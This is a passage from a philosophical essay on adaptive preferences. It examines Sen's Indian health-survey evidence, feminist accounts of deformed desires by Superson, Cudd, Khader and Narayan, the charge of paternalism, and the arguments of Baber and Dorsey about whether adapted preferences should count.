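The second conclusion depends on premise 4, which nearly states it. A desire theorist will deny that being shut out of public life harms a woman who really doesn't care about it and loses nothing else she wants. No survey could refute this denial. Cases like Jayamma's are meant to persuade us that it is wrong, but they may not test premise 4 on its own. The kiln wrongs Jayamma by paying her less for heavier work, and we could think so even if we thought her life was no worse for it. The lower pay also leaves her less money to raise her children, which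 she presumably cares about. To test premise 4, we need to imagine someone whose deprivation frustrates none of her desires, and few real people are like that.

### Widows near Calcutta and patients in Kerala

In 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, a public health institute surveyed the village of Singur, near Calcutta (Lal and Seal, 1949, *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944*). Widows were far less likely than widowers to describe their health as poor. Sen, who thought widows were the more deprived group, took their answers to reflect how little they had learned to expect.

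This comparison is suggestive, but it has other possible explanations. Women often married older men, so the widows may have been younger than the widowers. Who answered the questions also matters. In India's 2014 national health survey, one person, usually the head of the household, answered for everyone, and the odds of reporting an illness were about 1.7 times as high when people answered for themselves. If something similar happened in 1944, some widows' illnesses may have gone unreported because a son or brother-in-law answered for them.

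Sen's other main example, in *Health* (2002), compares Indian states. Kerala had India's highest life expectancy, about 74 years, and also by far its highest rate of reported illness. Bihar had poor schools and medical services, low life expectancy and some of the lowest rates of reported illness. People in the United States reported even more illness than people in Kerala. Anyone who relied on these reports would conclude that Bihar was the healthiest of the three places. Sen's explanation is that people with more education and better medical care are better able to recognize treatable conditions.

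The gap between the states has lasted. According to *Morbidity transition at the national and sub-national level and their determinants*, the number of people reporting illness in Kerala rose from 112 per 1,000 in 1995 to 370 in 2014, then fell to 294 in 2018. The figures for India as a whole were 56, 106 and 79. Some of Kerala's excess may be real, because people who live longer have more time to develop chronic diseases. But worsening health alone is unlikely to have more than tripled the rate in nineteen years.

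Subramanian, Subramanyam and colleagues (2009), in *Are Self-Reports of Health and Morbidities in Developing Countries Misleading*, tested Sen's view on Indian national surveys from the 1990s and 2004. People with no formal education, however, were about 2.5 times as likely as people with post-secondary education to report having been sick in the previous fifteen days. If deprivation generally stopped people noticing illness, or made them unwilling to mention it, the least educated should have reported less illness.

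*Morbidity in India since 1944* (Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap, 2017) found the same pattern in the 2014 survey, which covered 333,104 people. People with post-secondary education had 41% lower odds of reporting a recent illness than those with no formal education. Srinivasan and colleagues tentatively conclude that people of lower social status report worse health.

But their results also support part of what Sen says about the states. After they adjusted for age, sex, education, household spending and several other characteristics, the odds of reporting an illness were only about a third as high in Bihar as in Kerala. The two findings are compatible. Less educated people may report more illness than others in their state because they are sicker, while people may also report more illness in states with more clinics and more talk of treatable disease. So state averages of reported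 illness can be misleading about health even though poor people are not generally silent about their illnesses.

*Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently* notes that wealthier Indians tend to report more illness than poorer ones, even though poorer people die younger. In the 2014 data, the richest fifth of households were only about two percentage points more likely than the poorest fifth to report an illness. Some of that difference may arise because wealthier people can afford to see a doctor, who might find an illness they didn't know about.

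A better test compares what people report with a medical examination of the same people. Onur and Velamuri did this for hypertension and lung disease in *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India* (2018), and found that self-reports substantially understated both. This is direct evidence that people can be ill without reporting it. But hypertension often has no symptoms, and a man who doesn't know his blood pressure is high hasn't adapted his desires to it. He would presumably want treatment as soon as someone told him.

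The same problem affects the comparison of states. Sen's first premise is about what people want, whereas these surveys record whether people say they have been ill. Someone in Bihar might not report an infection because she has never heard of it, thinks her symptoms are normal, or has stopped hoping for treatment. Only in the last case has she reduced a desire to fit what seems feasible. The health data are therefore much better evidence that people's reports about their condition are unreliable than that deprivation shrinks their desires.

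### How far do people get used to hardship?

Researchers can test whether people adapt to a hardship by asking the same people every year how satisfied they are with their lives, then comparing their answers from before and after the hardship began. Germany has run a large survey of this kind since 1984, and Britain since 1991.

The results give less support to the idea of the contented poor than Sen's examples suggest. People who lose their jobs generally become less satisfied and mostly stay that way while they are out of work. Some studies of disability find hardly any recovery in life satisfaction, while others find a substantial but incomplete one. People in Germany who fall into poverty show little sign of getting used to it. Poorer people also tend to report lower life satisfaction than richer people in the same country. These findings fit Clark's judgement that evidence for adaptation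 in developing countries is limited.

Partial adaptation would still distort comparisons. Suppose a woman rates her life 7 out of 10 before an injury, 4 just after it, and 6 later, although her mobility has not improved. A survey would then show her worse off than before the injury by one point instead of three. Sen would say the later rating understates her loss. A hedonist might reply that if her days have become more enjoyable, her life has improved and the higher rating is accurate. More years of data would not settle this disagreement, because it is about premise 4.

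These surveys also have trouble detecting adaptation in the people Sen is most concerned with. A man who loses his job at forty remembers having one, and researchers can compare his answers from before and after. If someone has been poor since birth, neither she nor the researchers have an earlier period of comfort to compare with. If her expectations were low from the start, her satisfaction would never visibly fall and recover. So the German results count against the claim that people quickly get used to becoming poor, but they are less informative about people who have always been poor.

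A British study comes closer to testing this. Robeyns reports that the social policy researcher Tania Burchardt used a survey following people born in 1970 and found that their aspirations varied with their social background and experience. Among sixteen-year-olds who had the opportunity to stay in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced whether they did. This fits premise 1 fairly well, since it concerns what people aim for and not merely how they feel. But a teenager from a poor family may leave school because the family needs her wages, a financial pressure her richer classmates don't face. To tell whether she left for that reason or because she had lower aspirations, we would need to know whether she would have stayed if someone had replaced those wages.

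### Whose values does a list express?

If contentment doesn't determine how well a person's life is going, someone has to decide what does. Critics complain that a list of capabilities replaces the person's values with the theorist's, a charge of paternalism that feminist philosophers have debated. For example, a professor may value political participation and play more than a brick worker does, so the professor's list could judge the worker's life by the professor's priorities rather than the worker's.

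Capability theorists usually reply that they want to secure opportunities, which people remain free not to use. A person who fasts and a person who starves may be equally hungry, but the one who fasts could eat. A government that guarantees food to everyone doesn't stop anyone from fasting. Similarly, a rule that opened promotion at the kiln to women would not force Jayamma to apply or to change her opinion of her present job.

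This reply answers the worry about forcing people to live in a certain way but leaves two difficulties. The first is that opportunities cost money. If a village council can afford either a road or a girls' school, and most residents want the road, building the school gives priority to an opportunity they value less. The council may be right to build the school, but it can't justify that decision by saying that nobody has to attend.

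The second difficulty is that adaptation can affect how people use their opportunities. As Robeyns points out, a woman may have a real opportunity but believe that it isn't open to her, or that she shouldn't take it. An observer who counts only opportunities will record that she had the chance and declined it. Burchardt's sixteen-year-olds may include people like this. A capability theorist who accepts every refusal at face value therefore repeats the mistake that Sen attributes to utilitarians, but one who asks why people refuse has to start judging their choices again.

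The other main reply is that the people concerned should help decide which capabilities matter. Sen prefers this approach, and some researchers have tried it on a small scale. Robeyns describes Ina Conradie's work with women in a South African township, which relied on discussing their aspirations with them. Solava Ibrahim, who works on grassroots development, proposes that people reflect critically on their lives, form aspirations for something better and plan how to achieve it. In both cases, participants can tell an outsider that she has misunderstood them, perhaps because she did not notice why they had given something up.

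Adaptation can distort deliberation too. People raised to expect little may leave important things off the list because they assume they could never have them. Nussbaum's fixed list protects them against this, but it overrules them if they really don't want what is on it. Sen would rely on the discussion itself to change what they think is possible, and he mentions politics and paid work as having this effect.

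But suppose a series of meetings persuades Jayamma that she deserves promotion. Her new desire has outside causes, just as her old attitude did, so Sen needs a reason to give it more weight. He could say that she now knows about alternatives she had not considered, and can explain, after hearing objections, why she prefers one of them. That seems a good reason if the organizers would have accepted her deciding that she was happy where she was.

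## Feminist accounts of deformed desires and the charge of paternalism

Feminist philosophers have paid particular attention to adaptive preferences that benefit someone else. Jayamma's employer saves money as long as she accepts her wages, whereas nobody else gains when the fox decides that the grapes are sour. These philosophers call a desire "deformed" when oppression produces it and it then helps sustain that oppression.

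John Stuart Mill described such desires in the nineteenth century, complaining that men had wanted more than obedience from women and had used the whole of education to get it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Moral Psychology*, Sandra Bartky was one of the first philosophers to name them. She called them "repressive satisfactions" because the social order that produces these needs also controls the conditions for satisfying them.

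### How compliance becomes a desire

The standard example is the Deferential Wife, whom the philosopher Thomas Hill introduced in 1973. She buys the clothes her husband prefers, has sex when he is in the mood, and moves wherever he wants to live. She forms few interests of her own, and she ranks those below his. She thinks a woman's proper role is to serve her husband, and she is proud of doing it, though she doesn't think women are less able than men.

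Suppose she grew up in a place where few women could get a degree or a good job. She needed a husband's income, so she had reason to please him. He was generous when she deferred to him and cold when she didn't, and her neighbours praised her for being a good wife. After some years she wants to please him for its own sake, and would be puzzled if someone suggested she does it for the money.

So far, the story resembles sour grapes, since the options closed to her help explain what she wants. But her desire also keeps her from training for a job, so she depends on her husband more each year. He has no reason to change an arrangement that suits him. Her daughters see a wife who appears to like deferring, and they may conclude that wives are like this.

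The fox's disdain for the grapes, by contrast, doesn't put them further out of reach, and it isn't unjust that he can't reach them. He also turns against something he can't have, whereas the wife has come to want a life of service. Elster reserves his term for an unconscious process, but a deformed desire can be fully conscious, since the wife may know that she learned deference from her mother.

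Bartky held something like the view that satisfying a deformed desire benefits the oppressors instead of the woman who has it. She was writing about what she called the fashion-beauty complex, the industries and customs that set standards of feminine appearance. Trying to meet these standards takes time and money that women could have spent on their careers, and men gain from having fewer competitors. The encyclopedia entry acknowledges that women also gain something, such as compliments and dates, but reports that feminists usually consider these gains short-lived.

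The fact that men benefit from women's deference doesn't show that the women are worse off, because two people can gain from the same arrangement. If the Deferential Wife loves serving her husband, a desire theorist will count her satisfaction as a benefit to her, whatever her husband gets from it. A critic therefore needs a further argument. The critic might point to other desires that her deference frustrates, or to the harm it does to other women by confirming a stereotype, or might say that something is wrong with the desire itself.

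### Is the fault in her desire or in her options?

Anita Superson argues that something is wrong with the desire itself. In *Deformed Desires and Informed Desire Tests*, Superson (2005) objects that a desire theorist can't exclude deformed desires by counting only informed ones, even after also requiring that the person be free of psychosis. The Deferential Wife could learn all about divorce law, other women's careers and her own upbringing, and still want to serve.

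Superson therefore adds a requirement inspired by Kant, who held that every person has a worth that doesn't depend on her usefulness to anyone else. On Superson's view, it would be irrational for someone who appreciates her equal worth to adopt a deformed desire. The wife may reason well from a mistaken idea of her own worth, which she got from the people around her, so Superson doesn't have to call her stupid or illogical.

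This addition seems to identify what troubles people about the wife, but which desires count now depends on a moral claim. A desire theorist who wants to measure welfare without taking sides on how people should live can't easily accept that. The addition may also exclude fewer desires than Superson wants. A woman might be fully convinced that she is her husband's equal and still prefer running his household to any job she could get.

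Ann Cudd (1994) places more of the blame on the options available to women. In *Oppression by Choice*, she replies to writers who say that women can't be oppressed by the results of their own choices. One of them, the economist Victor Fuchs, attributed much of women's economic disadvantage to their stronger desire for children. Cudd thinks ideology does affect what women want, but that explaining their choices by ideology alone is disrespectful, because it treats women who have made hard choices as mere victims. She tries to show that any rational person would have chosen as they did.

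Cudd's example is a couple called Larry and Lisa, who have the same talents, education and experience. Neither is prejudiced about men's or women's work. They want children and believe that one parent should specialize in looking after them. Cudd cites figures from the 1980s that put the earnings of American women in paid work at about 64% of men's. At that ratio, if Larry can earn $50,000, Lisa can earn $32,000. If they care only about the family's income, Lisa will stay at home.

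Ten years later, experience has raised Larry's pay to $65,000, but Lisa's skills have gone out of date and she could earn only $28,000. Swapping roles would have cost the family $18,000 a year at the start and would now cost $37,000. Lisa would also be much poorer than Larry if they separated, so he can demand more from her while they are together. If most couples decide as they did, employers have a reason to expect women to leave, and the pay gap that began the cycle is likely to continue.

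Cudd says that an institution is coercive if it unfairly limits the choices of one group relative to others, even if everyone has the right to refuse. Suppose Ann would most like to marry Carl, and Beth would most like to marry Dan, but Carl prefers Beth and Dan prefers Ann. All four would rather marry their second choice than stay single. If only men may propose, each man proposes to his favourite, and each woman accepts the only offer she gets. If only women may propose, the women get their first choices and the men their second. Cudd uses a general version of this result to show that a custom can disadvantage women even when each of them is free to say no.

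Neither example requires anyone's desires to change. This makes Cudd's argument hard to dismiss as condescending, but it also means Lisa may not have a deformed desire at all. In later work, Cudd adds that oppressed people do come to want what oppresses them, and lose interest in things they would otherwise want or even need. Lisa might reach this point after ten years at home. Someone who surveyed her only then would hear that she prefers domestic life, and could cite her answer to explain why women earn less.

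### Khader's definition

Serene Khader wrote her 2011 book on adaptive preferences especially with development work among poor women in mind. She defines an adaptive preference as one that is inconsistent with basic flourishing, that a person formed in conditions that don't favour it, and that we believe she might change if she examined it critically and lived in better conditions.

Khader uses "basic flourishing" to mean a minimally decent life, with such things as adequate nutrition. She deliberately leaves the idea vague and wants people from different cultures to fill it in through actual discussion. Her definition of adaptive preferences covers conscious and rational preferences as well as unconscious ones. It doesn't require that bad conditions caused the preference, because she wants to avoid portraying people as merely victims of their circumstances.

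A well-fed fox who scorns grapes has no adaptive preference in Khader's sense, because going without them doesn't harm his basic flourishing. But a malnourished woman who prefers to leave the meat for her sons may have one, even if she has always preferred this and can explain why.

The third part of the definition relies on what Khader calls the Flourishing Claim, that people tend to choose what promotes their flourishing when they have the option. This makes the definition partly a prediction, which is useful because someone can test it by offering the woman more food. But suppose the Deferential Wife is so committed to deference that no argument or opportunity would change her mind. Her preference then seems to fall outside the definition, even though it is the preference her upbringing shaped most thoroughly.

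Khader denies that people with adaptive preferences lack autonomy. Her opponents hold either procedural or substantive theories of autonomy. Procedural theories say that autonomy depends on how a person forms or holds her preferences. Andrea Westlund, for instance, thinks an autonomous person must be ready to answer critics of her commitments. The Deferential Wife fails this test if she can give no good reason for putting her husband first, but a woman who cites the Bible to defend her deference and takes objections seriously passes it. Substantive theories say that the content of a preference also matters, so wanting to be subservient may itself count against a person's autonomy.

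Khader objects to both procedural and substantive theories. Procedural theorists claim to be neutral about how people should live, but she suspects they rely on an idea of the good life without admitting it. They also imply that anyone who fails their test can't think properly about her own choices. Substantive theorists imply that a woman's culture has given her values that disable her judgement. An official who applied either theory would conclude that such a woman can't make her own decisions, which Khader considers false and condescending.

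She also points out that people who fail to want what is good for them usually do so in only some areas of life. A woman who always eats last may argue fiercely with a landlord who cheats her. A visitor who had dismissed her as submissive would miss this, even though it is the most promising place to start.

### Three ways to misread a preference

Khader warns outsiders about three mistakes that can each make a reasonable choice look like an adaptive preference. Cudd, who reviewed her work in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, disagrees with Khader's definition but finds these warnings illuminating.

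The first mistake is to psychologize the structural, which means attributing to someone's mind what her limited options explain. Suppose a charity opens an evening reading class for women, and hardly anyone comes because the only road home is dangerous after dark. The organizers would make this mistake if they concluded that the women don't value literacy. The low attendance shows that the women rank their safety above reading, but not whether they would come if the class met at noon.

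Khader's second warning concerns imposed trade-offs, where circumstances can force people to give up one good to keep another. In one of her examples, a woman has unprotected sex with her husband despite the risk of HIV, because refusing would anger him and could leave her without his income and physically unsafe. She has no preference for unprotected sex as such, and she isn't failing to stand up for herself. Cudd finds the example odd, since the woman may be choosing the less immediate of two dangers, but that reading also makes her choice sensible.

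Khader nevertheless counts some forced trade-offs as adaptive preferences. She describes women who eat less than they need because keeping their male relatives happy is the best way to secure income and safety, as Knowles (2021) explains in *Beyond adaptive preferences*. *Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs* argues that such cases aren't adaptive preferences, using the example of a mother who marries off her ten-year-old daughter. The mother knows that child marriage is harmful and doesn't think it is good, but she can't feed her daughter and believes that a husband with money will keep the girl alive. Telling this mother that she has adapted to oppression would mean not listening to her, and would wrongly suggest that she needs persuading rather than food.

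The last mistake is to confuse difference with deprivation. A visitor who values privacy meets a young woman who lives with her parents, grandparents and two aunts, and concludes that she has never had the chance to want independence. The young woman may have plenty of what she values, including company and help with her children, and may think it would be sad to live alone as the visitor does.

These mistakes are easy to make because outsiders see only behaviour, and very different states of mind can produce the same behaviour. An experimental study, *Adaptive Preferences*, asked members of the public about a woman who endures domestic violence and found that they often attributed adaptive attitudes to her. The result shows how readily people make this diagnosis from a short description, but not how often it is right.

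### The charge of paternalism

Paternalism is overriding someone's wishes for her own good, as a parent might with a small child. Critics think the theory of deformed desires encourages paternalism in two ways.

The concept of deformed desires gives theorists an excuse not to believe what women tell them. A theorist takes a woman's complaints about her marriage as evidence of oppression, but if she says she is happy, the theorist may take this as evidence that the oppression has shaped her desires. Nothing she could say would then count against the theory. The philosopher Christina Hoff Sommers argues that women in democracies can vote and no longer undergo undemocratic indoctrination, so their preferences are authentic, and criticizing those preferences is patronizing and illiberal.

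Uma Narayan shares some of this concern but not Sommers's optimism about how free women are. In *Minds of Their Own*, Narayan (2002) describes two imaginary figures in Western discussions of women elsewhere. The prisoner of patriarchy hates every custom of her society and follows them only because others force her to, while the dupe of patriarchy approves of every custom and imposes them on herself. Narayan thinks most real women are neither.

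Her main example is the Pirzadas, a Sufi Muslim community whose women wear the burqa. The women she discusses made many complaints about the burqa and their seclusion that a dupe would not have made. The burqa was stifling in hot weather, they tripped into drains because they couldn't see properly, and they joked that it made them look like water buffaloes. They said that seclusion had kept them from education and left them ignorant of the world, like "frogs in a well".

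But the women also had reasons for wearing the burqa. Many felt it was part of who they were, and would have been uncomfortable in public without it. They cared about their families' approval and their own reputations. Some had found that a woman in a burqa can go out without changing her old clothes, or tell her husband she is going to the bazaar and then walk past him unrecognized on her way to the cinema.

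Narayan calls this bargaining with patriarchy. A custom often bundles things a woman wants with things she doesn't, and she lacks the power to separate them. Narayan compares this to Western women's attitudes to makeup. A woman who wouldn't go to work without makeup may resent the expense, enjoy the result and worry about what colleagues would think of her bare face. Few people would conclude that she has no mind of her own. Narayan also thinks women may judge their situation more realistically when oppression is blatant than when it is subtle. Some women she knew in India entered arranged marriages under strong pressure, with a fairly clear idea of what they were agreeing to.

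The second part of the charge is that calling desires deformed licenses outsiders to overrule them. Narayan asks readers to imagine police chasing women who wear makeup, threatening them with arrest and manhandling them while they scrub their faces. She regards compulsory unveiling as much the same, and no less patriarchal than compulsory veiling. To guard against such intervention, she proposes a very undemanding standard of autonomy. The state should respect the choice of any normal adult who has no serious cognitive or emotional impairment and whom nobody has literally coerced, even if she acted under heavy social pressure.

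Philosophers who list what everyone needs face a related complaint about their own authority. Jaggar (2006), in *Reasoning About Well-Being*, asks whether Nussbaum covertly relies on assumptions about her own moral authority when she justifies her list of capabilities. Even if Nussbaum has separate evidence that injustice distorted someone's objection to the list, she judges that evidence herself. Jaggar also criticizes Nussbaum for paying too little attention to unequal power, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics*. Power is unequal between a professor and the women she interviews, as well as between those women and their husbands.

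This case against interference is strong, but it doesn't settle whether satisfied desires are good evidence of welfare. Narayan's standard is about when the state may use force. One can respect a woman's decision to eat last, think it outrageous for anyone to stop her, and still notice that she is badly nourished. Narayan's standard also covers only what adults choose for themselves. The mother who can't feed her daughter is making a bargain too, but the ten-year-old who will have to live with it hasn't agreed to it.

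### Deliberating with the people concerned

Khader answers the charge of paternalism by making the women concerned partners in any intervention. An organization starts with only a vague idea of flourishing. Its staff and the women then work out together what is wrong in the women's situation, what they would consider an improvement, and how to bring it about. The staff can't simply impose their own values, because the women help decide the aims and the means.

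This works best where people want to flourish once they have discussed it. Khader admits that some don't, and that they are the hard cases for her theory. Cudd suggests that in those cases the organization could argue that the preference harms others by reinforcing their oppression. That would no longer be paternalism, since the aim would be to protect other women. But it would be a troubling argument to use against the oppressed, who would have to give up one of their few satisfactions for people they may never meet.

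A more practical problem is that people may not speak frankly to an organization that has something they need. *When Microcredit Doesn't Empower Poor Women* (2020) discusses women who take out small business loans but continue to act subordinate to their husbands, so that they get the money and keep the social approval of being a good wife. The essay contends that this deception is more than clever bargaining. A woman who lives this way for years may find it hard to tell what she chose from what she has learned to justify to herself.

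If these women can act deferential for their husbands, they can presumably act ambitious for a lender too. The organizers would then believe that discussion had revealed what the women really wanted. Jaggar's concern about power matters in practice here. Organizers would get better evidence if the women could disagree without risking their loans, or meet without the organizers present.

### Cudd's objection about autonomy

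Cudd thinks that Khader's case against the autonomy theories depends on a bad inference. Khader argues that it would be wrong or ineffective to advise people to abandon parts of their cultures, and concludes that their adaptive preferences can't be failures of autonomy. But whether a preference is autonomous is a question about the person, and we might prefer not to act on the answer. A doctor may have good reasons not to tell a patient at his daughter's wedding that he is an alcoholic, but those reasons don't affect whether he is one.

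Cudd acknowledges that this oversimplifies Khader's argument. Khader also claims that the autonomy theories classify some cases implausibly, which is a legitimate reason to doubt them. Still, the objection seems right that if a theory would encourage officials to behave badly, that is a reason to keep it away from officials, not to think it false.

Khader could concede the point without weakening her account much, because none of the three parts of her definition mentions autonomy. She could leave open whether the malnourished woman's preference is autonomous and still say that it is bad for the woman. Whether it is autonomous depends in any case on how demanding a notion of autonomy one uses. The Deferential Wife is autonomous by Narayan's standard as long as nobody is forcing her, but not by Westlund's.

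Cudd also objects, less convincingly, that if the problem isn't a lack of autonomy, oppressed people can't solve it by developing their own judgement and will need outside help. But women whose judgement is already good may instead lack money or numbers, and they can form a union or set up a savings club.

### Changing conditions instead of minds

Where a woman's choice is rational in her circumstances, Khader thinks interventions should aim to change only those circumstances. Cudd asks why anyone would still call her preference adaptive, since there is nothing wrong with it. But they agree about what to do, and the policy is attractive because nobody has to diagnose the woman. Narayan likewise supports protecting women's rights and giving them better access to education and jobs, but opposes banning the customs they follow.

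Changing conditions can also provide evidence that an interview can't. If a refuge opens and many women leave violent husbands, they probably hadn't been content to stay. If Lisa's wages rose to match Larry's and she went back to work, we would have reason to think that the earlier pay gap had kept her at home. The behaviour of people who don't change course is harder to interpret. They may like things as they are, or they may face another obstacle that the reformers haven't noticed.

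The conditions that matter also include how other people behave. Khader warns that a higher income doesn't empower a woman if her husband responds by beating her. Cudd objects that it would be wrong to let violent men decide whether women may earn more, and thinks policy should raise women's incomes and reduce domestic violence at the same time. This is surely correct as a goal, but a charity that can only raise incomes still has to consider what will happen to the women it helps.

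Some women go along with sexist practices even when their options are good. Knowles discusses the women whom the journalist Ariel Levy called Female Chauvinist Pigs. They joined enthusiastically in the "raunch culture" of the early 2000s, with its lap-dancing clubs and pole-dancing classes. Many were educated and well off, and some said other prestigious careers were open to them. Knowles argues that deprivation doesn't explain their behaviour, and that neither outside interference nor a calculated trade-off explains it fully.

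In her view, theorists of adaptive preferences assume that people naturally move towards flourishing unless something external stops them. She draws instead on the tradition of Heidegger, Sartre and Simone de Beauvoir, who thought people often flee their own freedom and find it easier to settle into a ready-made role. If this is true, better conditions won't always be enough, and Khader's Flourishing Claim is less reliable than it looks.

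One could reply that these women had absorbed sexist standards so completely while growing up that they no longer noticed them. Knowles thinks this risks ignoring what the women say about themselves, which is the complaint critics make about theories of deformed desire in general. She cites the philosopher Nancy Bauer, who says we must believe women who report real pleasure in self-objectification, but we needn't end the analysis there. Someone can enjoy a thing and still have reasons she herself would recognize for wishing she enjoyed it less.

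### Beliefs, choices, desires and values

Much of this disagreement may come from using one word for several states of mind. *The Importance of Disambiguating Adaptive States in Development Theory and Practice* broadly supports Khader and offers four replacement terms so that interveners can tell which state they are dealing with. The table applies them to a woman who always eats last and doesn't get enough.

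| What has adapted | What she might say | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | "Women don't need as much food as men." | Reliable information about nutrition |
| Choice | "There is a row if I take more." | Money of her own, or a husband who stops making rows |
| Desire | "I'm never very hungry these days." | The chance to eat properly for a while and see whether her appetite returns |
| Value | "A good mother feeds her family first." | Perhaps only more food in the house, so that she can do this and still eat |

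If an aid worker gets the category wrong, the help can be useless or harmful. A lecture on nutrition would insult a woman who knows she is hungry and is afraid of her husband. Extra money might do nothing for a woman who believes that meat is bad for women. The categories also combine, since a woman who chose for years to eat last may come to see it as a virtue.

Values need the most caution. Trying to change a woman's values may distress her and leave her less able to act, which counts against intervention even where the value is harmful. Khader's method faces a further problem with what psychologists call sacred values, which people treat as infinitely important and not comparable with anything else. A mother who sees her sacrifice this way would be offended by even a friendly invitation to discuss how much it is worth.

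## The case for counting adapted preferences like any others

A woman who eats last because her husband would otherwise get angry still wants more food, and she would take it if he didn't. Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, argues that most women in the literature on adaptive preferences are like her in that they already prefer better lives to the ones they have. A theory that measures welfare by preferences can therefore explain why they are badly off without a list of what is good for everyone.

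### Preferences without cravings

Baber accuses critics such as Nussbaum of confusing preferences with desires. When they say a poor woman doesn't desire clean water, they seem to mean that she doesn't yearn for it or get angry about going without. Baber agrees that this may be true, but she defines a preference as a disposition to choose. Someone prefers x to y if she would choose x after proper thought and with all relevant information. She needn't feel anything, and she may not know that she has the preference. A student who signs up for Spanish may in this sense prefer Sanskrit, if she would have chosen it had she known it existed.

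On this definition, the fox in the fable has preferred the grapes all along, provided he would jump for them as soon as someone lowered the vine. Losing the yearning spared him some frustration, which was the best he could do, but he would have been better off eating the grapes. Baber describes her own diet the same way. She no longer craves cheese and walks past it in the supermarket, but she would be better off if the dairy industry came up with a convincing low-calorie Stilton. A theory based on felt desires can't explain why getting the food would be better, because losing a craving ends the frustration just as satisfying it does.

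Baber applies the idea to Vasanti, the woman with the sewing machine, who for years had stayed with a husband who beat her. Baber ranks Vasanti's options like this, with the best first:

1. a home and no beatings
2. a home and occasional beatings
3. no home and no beatings

Vasanti thought she couldn't have the first option, because by custom a family did not take back a woman who had left her husband. So she chose the second over the third. When her family did take her in, she left him, which suggests her ranking hadn't changed. Khader worries that a preference theory would oblige us to satisfy deformed preferences. But in this case the theory gives us a reason to offer Vasanti the first option, since she ranks it above the one she settled for.

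The evidence is weaker for Jayamma, the uncomplaining brick worker. Baber criticizes Nussbaum for speculating about what was going on in Jayamma's mind. Baber's own claim that Jayamma would jump at a better job is probably right, but it is also a guess.

Nussbaum also describes malnourished women in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable clean water and apparently no anger about it. After a government consciousness-raising programme, they began to demand clean water, electricity and a health visitor. Nussbaum thinks the programme challenged entrenched preferences. Baber thinks the women simply learned what they could get. She doubts that, if asked beforehand, they would have said they enjoyed being malnourished. Her explanation seems better for water, since few people need to be persuaded to want it.

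Baber's argument is less convincing for moral attitudes. In Nigeria, the share of women who said that a husband may beat his wife fell from 44% in 2003 to 21% in 2013, and in Benin it fell from 39% to 10% over a similar period. Baber suggests that many of the women who said yes were reporting the local rules, not approving of them, and that schooling and wealth later showed them that other people live by different rules. This is possible, since the survey asked whether a husband is "justified", and a woman who has never met another moral code might not distinguish what the rules allow from what she approves of. But the figures would be the same if many women had sincerely approved of wife-beating and then changed their minds.

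### The cases Baber's theory doesn't reach

Some people don't take a better option when it arrives. In 1973, a robber held several employees hostage in the vault of a Stockholm bank. They became attached to him and his accomplice, rejected help from the authorities, and defended both men after being freed. One hostage, Kristin Ehnmark, telephoned the prime minister and begged him to let her leave with the robbers. Baber accepts that the hostages' preferences had really changed, but she thinks such changes are rare and that the women in Nussbaum's stories did not undergo one.

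Baber's main argument does not apply when a preference has really changed, so it matters a great deal how rare such changes are. The Deferential Wife may be such a case, if she would turn down a good job to go on serving her husband. Baber allows that some women may prefer to live under a code that subordinates them, even when they have all the relevant information. A preference theorist can say that such a woman is better off getting what she now prefers than not getting it. But the theorist can then no longer claim that the theory always identifies what she lost through her upbringing.

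It is also hard to say what counts as information. Suppose a woman says she doesn't want to vote, attends meetings for a month, and then wants to. She may have learned something about voting and been disposed to want the vote all along, or the meetings may have changed what she cares about. If Baber always chooses the first explanation, no one who comes to prefer a better life could have adapted to a worse one, and the theory becomes as hard to refute as the claim that every contented wife is a victim of her upbringing.

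Finally, Baber's theory covers less than Sen wanted from a measure of welfare. It ranks situations for one person, so it can show that Jayamma would be better off with a better job, but not whether she is worse off than her husband or a clerk in Delhi. Baber acknowledges that the theory isn't enough by itself to determine who should get scarce resources, and adds that Nussbaum's list of capabilities isn't either.

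### Does it matter that the preference adapted?

Suppose someone's preference has changed, and closed options changed it. Dorsey (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, takes no position on whether the usual examples are troubling. He argues that if they are, it can't be because they are adaptive. He intends this to apply to morality and political justice as well as to what is good for a person. The reasoning can be reconstructed like this:

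1. Many adapted preferences trouble nobody. Most adults have stopped wanting to fly like birds.
2. So the fact that a preference has adapted is not enough to make it troubling.
3. Every troubling example has some further feature. The person wants something harmful, or doesn't know what else is possible, or has lost a freedom she was entitled to.
4. That feature would be just as troubling in a preference that had not adapted.
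5. So the further feature explains the trouble, and the adaptation adds nothing to the explanation.

If this is right, philosophers should discuss harm, ignorance and lack of freedom directly, and stop revising their theories to make an exception for adaptive preferences. Bruckner's defence of adapted preferences is more cautious, since it still requires them to pass a special test, which is to survive reflection.

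The argument depends mostly on steps 3 and 4. We can test them on two people with the same preference but different histories. Pavel and Anton live in the same fishing town, and both prefer to stay there for the rest of their lives. Pavel worked abroad for ten years and came home because he liked the town better. Anton also wanted to go abroad, but the government refused him a passport when he was twenty, and after a few years he stopped wanting to leave.

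Anton may know less than Pavel about life elsewhere. If so, his ignorance is a reason to doubt his preference, as Dorsey would expect. So suppose that Anton knows as much as Pavel, having learned it from letters, films and talks with returning sailors. Then the government changes its policy and sends him a passport. If he leaves on the next boat, he had preferred to go all along, in Baber's sense. If he puts the passport in a drawer and stays, it is hard to say why staying should be worse for him than it is for Pavel. The government still wronged him at twenty, but it would have wronged him just as much if he had never stopped wanting to leave.

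*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* replies to Dorsey that adaptation can involve an error of its own, because some people change the meaning of the reasons behind a preference. Anton might once have said that he wanted adventure, meaning strange cities. Now he says that fishing gives him all the adventure he needs. He seems to be applying the same standard, but he has changed what the word covers. This would be a fault in his reasoning even if he knew everything about life abroad. Dorsey could answer that the preference is troubling because of this error, not because it is adaptive. Someone free to travel might redefine "adventure" in the same way to please a fiancée who hates travelling.

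So the comparison mostly supports Dorsey about what makes a preference bad for the person who has it. But before the passport arrives, an observer may know only that Anton says he is happy to stay and that he had no choice. That gives her more reason to check his answer than Pavel's. Similarly, a court examines a witness more closely if one side has paid him, because payment makes mistakes and lies more likely, even though it doesn't make his testimony false. The category of adaptive preferences can help an observer decide whose answers to check, even if it explains nothing about welfare.

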